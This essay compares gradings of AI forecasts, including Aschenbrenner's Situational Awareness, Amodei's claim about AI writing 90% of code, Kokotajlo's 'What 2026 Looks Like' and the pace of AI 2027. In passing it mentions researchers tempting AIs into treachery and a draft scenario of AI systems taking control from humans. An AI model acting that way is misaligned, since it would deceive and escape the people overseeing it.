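Jamie Harris graded the essay's main themes in *How did Leopold do?* (March 2026). A forum user called Edison judged eight predictions in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026): three were on track, one was wrong, two were open, and two were too early to grade. The two that were too early to grade were an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 to 2029 and superintelligence in the 2030s. The table compares the other six, plus a revenue claim that Edison discussed but did not count among the eight.

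| Claim | Edison | Harris | Why they differ, if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Benchmarks about as expected, but no "drop-in coworker" yet | Reading: test scores or whole jobs |
| Computing power and algorithms keep improving at the same pace | On track | Algorithms ahead of the forecast | Hardly at all |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, exceeded | Ahead of the forecast | They agree |
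| Open-source models fade | Wrong | Missed that they would thrive | They agree |
| AGI by 2027 | Open | Unresolved, but more credible than six months before | They agree |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | Behind, deadline not reached | Reading: the pace or the deadline |
| AI revenue reaches $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | Well behind | Somewhat behind | Facts and reading |

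The agreement between Harris and Edison is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Harris left the substantive analysis to Anthropic's model Claude, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. Edison also used Claude for much of the research and drafting, and relied on Harris for one of the revenue figures.

On college graduates, Edison justified the grade by citing GPT-5.4's score of about 83% on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work. But Edison would change the grade to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, the best models still couldn't finish most entry-level tasks without a person fixing their work. That is the stricter coworker standard, which Harris had found that AI did not yet meet.

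Edison's verdict on Aschenbrenner's open-source forecast depends on a paraphrase. In his first chapter, Aschenbrenner wrote that open source "will have a much harder time competing". Edison graded the claim that open source would fade, and judged it wrong because the best open-source models were only three to six months behind. A reader disputed that lag, saying it was much longer, and also thought investors' money showed that the leading companies had a lasting advantage. Edison conceded that the leaders could keep such an advantage without open source fading, but defended the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy proposals depend on it. The verdict seems right for the claim that open source would fade, but a lag of three to six months does little to show whether open source is having "a much harder time competing".

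On revenue, Harris's highest figure was $60 billion a year. Edison also cited spring reports of over $25 billion for OpenAI and about $20 billion for Anthropic. One of Harris's readers thought that missing by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially before April, and Harris softened the wording. A third grading, Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), tested the threshold against one company, Google, which hadn't reached it. Microsoft hadn't either, with $37 billion according to Ed Zitron, whose figures appeared in beSpacific's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta to spend $1 trillion in 2027 on AI* (2026). Combining the companies' revenues brings the claim much closer to success. Microsoft's $37 billion, Zitron's $15 billion for Amazon, and the spring figures for OpenAI and Anthropic total about $97 billion. But that sum counts some money twice, since Zitron says OpenAI supplied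 at least 71% of Microsoft's figure and Anthropic 80% of Amazon's. Without those payments the total is about $59 billion, close to Harris's figure.

In the first version of *Leopold Aschenbrenner: Situational Awareness Two Years On*, Dubach called eight political and economic predictions "falsified". The August update uses the same evidence, up to 21 May 2026, but describes the political predictions as mostly unfulfilled or reversed. It also describes the verdict as provisional, because some deadlines run to 2028 or the end of the decade. The update is fairer, because a forecast that a government will start a project has not been falsified if the government can still start it before the deadline.

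All three graders leave the AGI forecast open. Edison plans to settle it on 1 January 2028 and to grade it wrong if no system has by then automated "a meaningful fraction of AI research engineering". Edison has asked readers to help define "meaningful" before the deadline. Even a precise fraction would be an easier test than Aschenbrenner's, because he wrote of a system that could "fully" do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. If AI does 40% of that work at the end of 2027, Edison could reasonably grade the forecast correct, though a strict reader could disagree.

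### Ninety percent of whose code?

In a public interview on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and predicted this would happen "in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said that within twelve months AI "may" be writing practically all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

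The press stated Amodei's forecast more strongly than he did. Fortune (2025) wrote of "90% of all the code produced", and Entrepreneur wrote that he predicted AI would write every line within a year. Both articles quoted his "may" but left it out of their own summaries.

The three-to-six-month window ended on 10 September 2025. In October, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) set out several ways to read the remark. They differ importantly in whether they count all useful code or only merged code, which programmers have added to a shared code base that colleagues use or the company might release.

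| Whose code | Which code | AI's share | Was it 90% in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | Merged | Around 90% in October 2025 | Probably, or very nearly |
| All of Anthropic | Merged | Around 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | No |
| All of Anthropic | Anything useful, including scripts run once | Closer to 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Possibly |
| Some of Anthropic's business partners | Not specified | 90%, according to Amodei | Nobody outside can check |
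| All professional programmers | Merged | No reliable count | Almost certainly not |

The last verdict is an inference. If AI was writing only half of the merged code at a company that sells an AI programmer, its share of the code across the whole profession was very probably lower.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based its October estimates on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. The figure for May 2026 comes from Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Anthropic benefits if people believe its models write most of its software, and no outsider has audited the count. Even if the count is accurate, a share of "over 80%" fourteen months after the remark could still have been below 90%.

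Amodei himself interpreted his prediction in different ways. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90% of the code" at Anthropic, a range within which the prediction could be either right or wrong. The next month he told Marc Benioff, head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research criticised him for not clearly correcting the record, since journalists repeated the stronger version.

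Redwood Research also tried to score the remark. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and perhaps a 65% chance by the six-month mark. If the remark is read as being about merged code, that leaves 35% for what actually happened. A rival who had given that outcome 70% would have beaten Amodei by one bit on the logarithmic score, where each bit is a doubling of the probability given to the actual outcome. The post's author guessed at a winning margin slightly above one bit. But Amodei could reasonably object that the 65% is a reconstruction and that he never gave it.

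The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much AI helps. If an engineer writes 100 useful lines a day and an AI adds 900 that nobody much needs, AI writes 90% of the code but the engineer gets no more done. Redwood Research guessed that if AI really wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic, engineers there would be less than twice as productive. One reader expected them to be at least four times as productive, reasoning that good companies check the quality of code before merging it.

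### Musk and the other forecasts for 2025

In *2025 in AI predictions*, a review posted on the discussion site LessWrong, Jessica Taylor also marked Amodei's remark false, but for a different reason. Redwood Research counted merged lines of code and found too few, while Taylor thought the number of lines was irrelevant.

The review includes Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Taylor judged it "mostly false" and said that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate. An AI can outperform any doctor on medical knowledge and still fail at something a child finds easy. Musk didn't specify whether AI has to be smarter on average, at most things or at everything. He later said he expected an AI "smarter than any human at anything" in 2025, or 2026 "for sure". That forecast is much easier to refute, because a single mental task at which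 some person still beats every AI would be enough.

Other people in the review made forecasts specific enough that Taylor could settle them briefly and readers can see how wrong they were. One user predicted a score of 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the high score at that point was 37.2%, by Gemini 3 Pro. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. None did, so his squared gap is 0.36.

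Of the 12 forecasts for 2025 that Taylor evaluated, one was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated language models. The correct forecast came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, who predicted that no system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had agreed with Miles Brundage. Taylor picked the forecasts for convenience and pointed out that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI, so the results don't show that forecasters in general expect too much.

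### What "partial" can hide

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes predictions each year and grades them the next. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades the ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses. The hit rate is 20% if partials count for nothing, 45% if they count for half, and 70% if they count in full. Partials were much rarer in earlier years, when they made up only eight of 59 predictions.

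The five partials look quite different when read against their original wording.

| Prediction | What happened | Verdict on the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents triggers the first NATO or UN emergency debate on AI security | The UN Security Council discussed AI risks, but there was no evidence of an emergency debate after an attack | Miss |
| Trump issues an order banning state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the Court made no such ruling | Miss |
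| Opposition to data centres sways some midterm or governors' elections in 2026 | Critics of data centres won primaries, but the November elections were still to come | Too early |
| AI agents make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish | Several groups reported discoveries, but there was no broad agreement on their significance | Depends on "meaningful" |
| A film made with significant use of AI wins "major audience praise" and sparks backlash | An AI short won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC declined to show it after a backlash | Depends on "major" |

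Only the last two would require an arbiter to decide what a word means. Each of the first two is a joint prediction that came partly true, and giving half credit rewards the forecaster for adding a dramatic second half that didn't happen. The prediction about elections needed another month.

The report was also generous in scoring hits. It counted a Chinese company's lead on one web development leaderboard as overtaking the US "on a major leaderboard". Two of the three misses had tests that left little room for generous scoring. One required more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales to come from AI agents, and the other required a title to be the most watched on the streaming site Twitch. Under this system, forecasters could improve their records by leaving out the numbers.

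Earlier grades have the same problem. The report graded as partial a 2018 prediction that deep learning would keep dominating the discussion, with the comment "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". It gave the same grade to a prediction that the authorities would investigate an AI media company for misuse around the 2024 US election, noting "Not yet, but there's still time." Over all 69 predictions, the hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. Neither figure is much evidence of skill, because the predictions have no probabilities and some were very safe, such as limited progress on global AI governance. One of the nine predictions for 2027 is just "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI.

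### When a loose claim is still useful

The best defence of loose claims is that people can make them before anyone has a good way to measure their subject. When Aschenbrenner published his essay, METR hadn't yet introduced its time-horizon measure. He wrote that models could usefully think for the equivalent of only a few minutes, and that fairly small changes to the algorithms might extend this to months. Later that year, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In early 2024, it would have been hard to write a forecasting question with strict criteria about how long models could usefully think, and readers who took the loose claim seriously learned something important early.

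Aschenbrenner told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he was often "trying to tell the modal story", meaning the most likely course of events, because he wanted to be concrete. Dubach thinks this works well for steady trends, such as computing power and energy use, but badly for elections and alliances. The gradings fit this view, though political predictions with deadlines in 2028 could still come true.

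Loose wording does little harm when the result passes every reasonable threshold. Aschenbrenner expected GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, "to fall" within a generation or two of models, but he didn't define "fall". At the time, the best model he cited scored about 60%, and people with PhDs in the relevant subject scored about 80%. Dubach reports 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, well above both. "AGI by 2027" is much more likely to be disputed, because AI could be doing a large part of AI research by then and still be unable to do many other jobs.

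The defence is weaker for Amodei, because Anthropic could already count its merged lines of code in March 2025, and he could have named that measure in a few extra words. Still, he was right about the direction. By Anthropic's account, Claude's share of its merged code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. His forecast would have helped a student wondering whether programming was about to change, but a software company that cut its hiring for autumn 2025 because of the headlines would have acted too soon.

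Redwood Research worried that criticism like its own could discourage executives from making any specific predictions, and promised to praise those who make meaningful short-term ones. It asked Anthropic to forecast, for the next three to twelve months, such things as which software engineering tasks AI will be able to do by itself and how much AI will speed up the company's engineers.

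## "What 2026 Looks Like": a five-year scenario at the end of its term

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI as if they were already happening. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and OpenAI released ChatGPT fifteen months later. Amodei made one main claim with one deadline, but Kokotajlo made dozens and tied each to a calendar year. He gave no probabilities or resolution criteria, but many of the claims are concrete enough to check, and by late 2026 nearly all of their dates have passed.

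### One year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the most realistic history of 2022 he could, then took it as given and wrote the history of 2023 that would follow, and so on up to 2026. He wrote the story for a workshop on such "vignettes", where participants were meant to read each other's histories and attack the implausible parts, for example by asking whether the US government would step in at that point (Kokotajlo, 2021, *Vignettes workshop*). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a better-known scenario, later used the same method.

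Kokotajlo wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most authors do, because real events don't unfold that way. He also wanted more detail than earlier AI stories had. He liked those by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, but they had no dates and hardly any numbers.

The method follows the way probabilities multiply along a chain of events:

$$P(\text{story})=P(2022)\times P(2023\mid 2022)\times P(2024\mid 2022,2023)\times\cdots$$

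However, choosing the most likely next year at every step doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose 2022 can go two ways, A with a 60% chance and B with a 40% chance. After A, three versions of 2023 are equally likely, so each two-year story that begins with A has a 20% chance. After B, one version of 2023 has a 90% chance, so that two-year story has a 36% chance. A writer who works year by year picks A and ends up with a story that has a 20% chance instead of the one with 36%.

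Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible. At several points he kept an event he found implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

| Year | Main claims |
|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, is obsolete. The big companies have models of similar size that also learn from images. Chatbots are fun but erratic. |
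| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue repays this within about a year. The hype is "insane", but most new apps don't work yet. |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model. The hype fades. New factories ease the chip shortage. The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. AI propaganda spreads. |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Companies run models for longer before they answer instead of making them bigger. |
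| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly. Chips are short again. World economic growth has not sped up. The internet has split into political territories. |

In the story, AI systems increasingly work in "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's word for groups of models that hand parts of a task to one another or check one another's work. Developers now call these agent frameworks or scaffolding.

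### The grading of 2022 to 2024

Jonny Spicer graded the first three years in February 2025. Spicer (2025), in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, had announced a project to automate parts of a method from the research group Arb, and Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) uses Arb's two scales. Correctness is 0 for a claim that is unambiguously wrong, 1 for one that is ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for one that is unambiguously right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

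| Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Already generally known |
| 2 | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Speculative but on trend |
| 4 | Above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Spicer found 35 claims. The last two columns below follow from the counts for each year.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Total | Share fully right | Average correctness |
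|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% | 1.34 |

Spicer's total line has 8 ambiguous claims and 6 wrong ones, which doesn't match the yearly rows. The published average of 1.43 out of 2 would fit 21 right, 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong. Spicer changed several scores after showing a draft to someone else, so the figures may come from different versions. The record looks good with either average.

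Accuracy fell as the claims looked further ahead, as expected, but the numbers are small. One more correct claim in 2024 would have raised that year's share to the 2023 level. The rise in plainly wrong claims, from 1 in 10 to 5 in 16, is slightly stronger evidence of a decline.

The grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relying mostly on intuition and sometimes a quick web search. Eli Lifland saw the draft but did not check every claim carefully, and he was hardly independent, having co-written *AI 2027*. Spicer also gave the claim "The hype is building" the same weight as a figure for the largest training run in the world.

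Even the list of claims depends on who reads the story. Spicer also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, extract claims, and it found two valid ones that Spicer had missed, including one where Kokotajlo used the word "predict". The model was much worse at grading. Its correctness scores differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 points on a scale with a range of only two points, partly because it couldn't search the web.

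Some of the grades are open to argument. Spicer thought one of the most impressive claims was that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Spicer first cited a model that had used only 3.5×10²⁴, which would have made the forecast about 14 times too high. After a reader pointed to Grok-2, which used about 3×10²⁵, Spicer cited that instead. To settle the claim properly, a grader has to find the largest run, and companies often don't publish how many operations their runs used.

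Spicer was equally impressed by the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. But in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier (2026) told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed. The two verdicts are both defensible because "substantially" has no agreed size. Spicer marked the claim that hype would fade in 2024 as wrong, while a reader thought it was exactly right.

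In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", with a few exceptions. One is that the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024. Counting this as an error seems too strict, because Kokotajlo wrote that the two countries were in a "full-on chip battle" in 2024, which they were, and didn't say when it had begun. He also referred in passing to political campaigns before "Harris' election". Kamala Harris did run in 2024, which few people could have been sure of in 2021, but she lost.

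For comparison, Spicer used Arb's scores for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. According to Cold Takes, Arb took about eight weeks to collect hundreds of predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and hired contractors to score them. "Smartness" in the table is each claim's correctness multiplied by its difficulty, averaged over all claims.

| Forecaster | Average correctness | Average smartness | Smartness divided by correctness |
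|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2022 to 2024 | 1.43 | 3.37 | 2.4 |
| Asimov | 0.82 | 2.50 | 3.0 |

Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most about three. The last column, which is not in Spicer's post, gives the average difficulty of each man's claims, weighted by how correct they were. Kokotajlo did better because he was right more often, although the claims Asimov got right were harder. Different people judged the difficulty, though, and did so with hindsight. The smartness formula also oddly gives 5 points to a half-right claim of difficulty 5, but only 4 to a fully right claim that experts already agreed on.

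Asimov may be a weak standard of comparison. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Dan Luu reviewed many old predictions and concluded, contrary to Arb, that futurists' record is quite bad.

### How 2025 and 2026 turned out

Nobody seems to have graded the last two years claim by claim, as Spicer did for the first three. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed the story in December 2026 but relied on Spicer's grading and Collier's interview. In that interview, held partway through the final year, Kokotajlo judged his own work and often gave figures from memory. He also readily conceded several failures, which makes his account more believable. The verdicts below are based on the interview and any other available evidence.

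| Claim | Year | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies run models for longer before they answer | 2025 | OpenAI released such a model in late 2024, and others followed | Right |
| AI matches human experts at Diplomacy | 2025 | An AI called Cicero roughly did so in 2022 | Right event, wrong year |
| Games are the training ground for AI agents | 2025–26 | Companies used maths, coding and web research | Wrong |
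| Training a given model costs 1% of what it did in 2020 | 2025 | Algorithms seem to have improved much faster than he assumed | Probably too cautious |
| Researchers tempt AIs into treachery and get confusing results | 2025 | Collier and Kokotajlo agree that this happened often | Right |
| A popular LessWrong post turns out to be mostly AI-written | 2025 | Neither of them could remember one | Probably wrong |
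| AI assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | They write much of the code at some companies | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | 2026 | Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions | Right, if low |
| Chips are short while new factories go up | 2026 | Chips are short, but the shortage of the early 2020s never eased as he expected | Mostly right |
| AI has not sped up world economic growth | 2026 | Full-year figures come out in 2027 | Open |
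| AI propaganda has poisoned public debate | 2026 | Some exists, with no clear sign of a large effect | Mostly wrong |
| The internet has split into political territories | 2026 | No such split | Wrong |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings in interesting ways | 2026 | Some do, and companies differ | Partly right |

The claim about running models for longer is probably the best in the story. Kokotajlo told Collier that at each step he had asked what the obvious next use of the technology was. A model that predicts text can learn to write answers, then to write notes to itself before answering, and after that several models can share the work. He thinks he was lucky to get the years so nearly right. The other half of the claim, that making models bigger was no longer "cool", goes too far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that pretraining,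 the stage in which companies train models on ever more data with ever more computing power, kept driving progress alongside longer thinking and agent scaffolding.

"The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" is vague enough that a generous grader could have accepted it a year early, but by 2026 a strict grader could accept it too. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its merged code in May, and customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic billions of dollars that spring. Both are strong evidence that assistants were doing serious work.

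Kokotajlo was also right about revenue at the start of the boom. He had written that by 2023 the companies would earn back their training costs within about a year. Collier says OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, or about $170 million a month, when a large training run cost $100 million or more. That satisfies the claim as he wrote it, but it doesn't mean OpenAI was profitable, because the company also had to pay its staff and run the models for its users.

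Kokotajlo's figures for the cost of training were too cautious. He expected better algorithms to cut the computing power needed for a giant model to a tenth between 2020 and 2025, and cheaper computing to cut the cost to a tenth again. He based this on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra but assumed somewhat faster progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review of her forecast, found that algorithms had improved by 200% a year, not the 30% she assumed, according to a reader who quotes it in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. An improvement of 200% a year is a tripling each year, or a factor of about 240 over five years. Kokotajlo's factor of ten needs only 58% a year.

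Kokotajlo was wrong about games. In the story, researchers build a website where AIs play Diplomacy with a million people, and this produces the technology behind the assistants of 2026. Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, came three years earlier than in the story, and he recalls that it could compete with people only when they didn't know it was an AI. The assistants came from training on other tasks. He also expected them to play video games with their users. He hadn't considered how expensive it is for a model to process live video, or how little extra revenue a company would make from it, and he told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math".

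Chip factories took longer to build than Kokotajlo expected. Spicer counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, of which only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier suggested that people who are bullish on AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth, saying that, if anything, he had underestimated how far AI would spread. But people can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, so the spread of AI is weak evidence about how long construction takes. The factories are also only one case, which isn't enough to settle the disagreement.

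The largest failure is the political story, which takes up much of 2024 and about a third of 2026. Kokotajlo imagined governments, campaigns and companies training AI on people's reactions in order to shift their opinions. Because such systems are expensive, small groups use a big company's systems and accept its censorship. By 2026 in the scenario, the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia each control a part of the internet. A Christian coalition founded by Mormons has its own email program, social network and payment service.

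Kokotajlo says he "basically missed this", though he thinks the propaganda might be as powerful as he wrote without anyone realising it, because the people who run bots don't publish their results. That is possible, but the forecast would still be wrong, because in the story the effects are obvious and people look back on 2021 as the good old days of open debate. People would also have noticed a separate Christian payment system. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and the founding of Truth Social were small steps towards this kind of separation, but Kokotajlo notes that many people on the left stayed on Twitter.

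### Whether the technical claims did better

Spicer's impression was that Kokotajlo's specific technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society. Nardo agrees, and argues that people who forecast AI well did so by taking steady trends in computing power seriously, but that they can't use these trends to predict how politicians or voters will respond. Like Spicer and Nardo, an older post, *Futurism's Track Record*, relies on impressions rather than a count of correct predictions. It reports that futurists in general did fairly well at predicting what would be technically possible and badly at predicting its long-term social consequences.

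The 13 claims above don't support a simple divide between technical and social forecasts. The first six rows are about what AI can do or how people build and study it. Of these, two are right, one has the wrong year, and three are wrong or probably too cautious. Of the seven about the economy and society, two are right, two are mostly or partly right, two are wrong or mostly wrong, and one is open. Someone else would choose and sort the claims differently, and the technical hits matter more than the LessWrong post. But Nardo's contrast also depends on the sorting. The list of "mostly technical" successes includes revenue in 2023 and chatbots that talk about their feelings, which are at least as much about business and culture.

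The social claims divide more clearly. Kokotajlo did well on the economic ones (revenue, the number of users and the arrival of useful assistants) and badly on the political ones (propaganda and the split internet). Economic claims aren't always easier to forecast, however. In December 2024, a forecaster at Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025 that were somewhat too high on benchmark scores but much too low on AI revenue.

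Kokotajlo's account of his political mistake suggests one reason for the difference, which is that companies can switch political sides after an election, while a trend in computing power can slow down but doesn't reverse in that way. In 2021, he says, many technology companies seemed to lean left and to steer debate through their moderation decisions. He extended that trend, added AI, and expected the right to respond by building its own platforms. Instead, the companies moderated less, and some switched sides and supported Donald Trump.

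His story also starts from the doubtful claim that most Americans get their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, told him this was probably an exaggeration, since many older people relied on television, radio and print. The political misses on propaganda, censorship and the split internet all rest on the assumption that powerful organisations would quickly use AI to influence public opinion, so a grader who lists them as three failures is largely counting the same mistake three times.

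### Why the whole story was almost sure to be wrong

Suppose a forecaster makes 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true. She should expect to get about 28 of them right, which would be an excellent result. The chance that all 35 come true is

$$0.8^{35}\approx 0.0004$$

or 0.04%, about 1 in 2,500. For an even chance of getting the whole story right, she would need to be about 98% sure of every claim.

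Claims in a story usually aren't independent, which raises the chance that they are all true. If the 35 claims came in seven groups of five, and the claims in each group were either all true or all false, the chance would rise to 0.8⁷, or 21%. It can never be higher than the chance of the least likely claim. The links between claims can also be weaker than they look. In Kokotajlo's story, the assistants of 2026 depended on the Diplomacy players of 2025, but the assistants arrived even though the Diplomacy part had failed.

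Detail still makes a story more convincing. The claim "by 2026 the internet has split into political territories" sounds more convincing if the writer adds "because small groups can't afford their own AI and have to take a big company's software with its censorship". The longer version can't be more likely, since it is true only if the shorter one is. But it gives the reader a cause, and people easily mistake a story whose parts fit together for a probable one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

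Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, because each layer of speculation lowers the probability. He sees scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasts. His main argument is that writing out the steps to an outcome can change how plausible it looks. Each step toward an outcome that seemed absurd may turn out to be reasonable, or an outcome that seemed reasonable may turn out to depend on a step the writer can't explain. He also thinks people who argue about a "fast" or "slow" arrival of advanced AI would understand each other better if each side wrote down what it expected to happen.

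The best evidence for his view is the part about chatbots' feelings. Few people were asking about this in 2021, and Kokotajlo says he thought of it only when he reached that point in the story and had to imagine what millions of people would ask a chatbot every day. He expected companies to start with chatbots that deny having feelings, which they did, and users to find this boring. Anthropic has since given its models a more open-ended character, while OpenAI still presents its models more as tools. Kokotajlo now thinks he put too much weight on market forces.

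He also wrote the part about video games in detail, but doing so didn't expose its problem, which a rough estimate of cost and revenue would have shown. Writing a story reveals gaps only if the author or a critical reader checks the numbers.

Kokotajlo challenged anyone who used the story's errors against him to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. Comparing forecasters with their rivals instead of with perfection is reasonable, and a scenario with many checkable claims deserves some credit for the risk of being wrong. But people went back to grade this story partly because it had become famous for being right, so a fairer test would also include scenarios that have been forgotten.

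Readers can also agree with each step of a story without seeing where it leads. In a later review of the post, Kokotajlo wrote that many people who expected advanced AI to be at least 20 years away had found the story about right. He thought they had overlooked how close the story's 2026 AI was to doing AI research by itself. When he wrote the story, his median date for advanced AI was around 2029. His unfinished draft for 2027 had AI systems taking control from humans, with a singularity between 2027 and 2029. He published the earlier years first because he found the takeover difficult to write.

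## AI 2027: a scenario graded by its pace

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, now working with a team called the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*. They presented it as the sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", and it returns to the years that he had left unpublished in 2021. *AI 2027* follows an invented company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 to the full automation of its coding in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. It defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task.

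AI 2027 gives dated figures throughout its story for benchmark scores, the leading company's revenue and valuation, computing power, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A dashboard beside the text updates these figures as the reader scrolls. Spicer could only mark the 2021 claims as right, wrong or ambiguous, but with dated numbers a grader can also measure how fast real events are progressing compared with the scenario.

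### What the title year meant

AI 2027 puts superintelligence in 2027, earlier than some of its authors expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median year for an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the story. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Eli Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, the milestone just before the explosion in the story.

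The most likely year for an event can easily come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees only a 30% chance that the event will have happened by the end of it. Her median is 2029, when her running total passes 50%.

Newspapers missed this distinction. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's earlier model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* then compared the new date, the early 2030s, with 2027. The article also quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the authors' own dates were already later than 2027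 when they published the scenario. Comparing medians gives a much smaller change, with Lifland's moving from 2030 to the early 2030s.

### How the authors measure pace

The authors write a detailed trajectory, wait, check how fast events are following it, and then make their forecast of the future faster or slower to match. They express the speed as a pace multiplier:

$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{actual progress}}{\text{progress predicted for the same period}}$$

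A pace of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as in the story.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, makes a simple example. The authors started from a best score of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, which they published in February 2026, the best real score by then was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The pace is therefore

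$$\frac{74.5-72}{85-72}=\frac{2.5}{13}\approx 0.19$$

Dividing 74.5 by 85 gives 0.88, which overstates the pace because AI systems had scored most of those points before the scenario began. The pace also depends on the date of the check. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%. If "mid-2025" means August, AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points in four months, while the actual gain was 9 points in nine months. That is 1 point a month against a predicted 3.25, a pace of 0.31.

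A valuation moves in jumps, when investors agree on a new price, so comparing dates makes more sense for this measure. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. Two divided by six gives a pace of 0.33.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
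|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | About 0.19 |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | About 0.33 |
| Annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly on schedule, largest training run uncertain | Near 1 |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | One set of measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |

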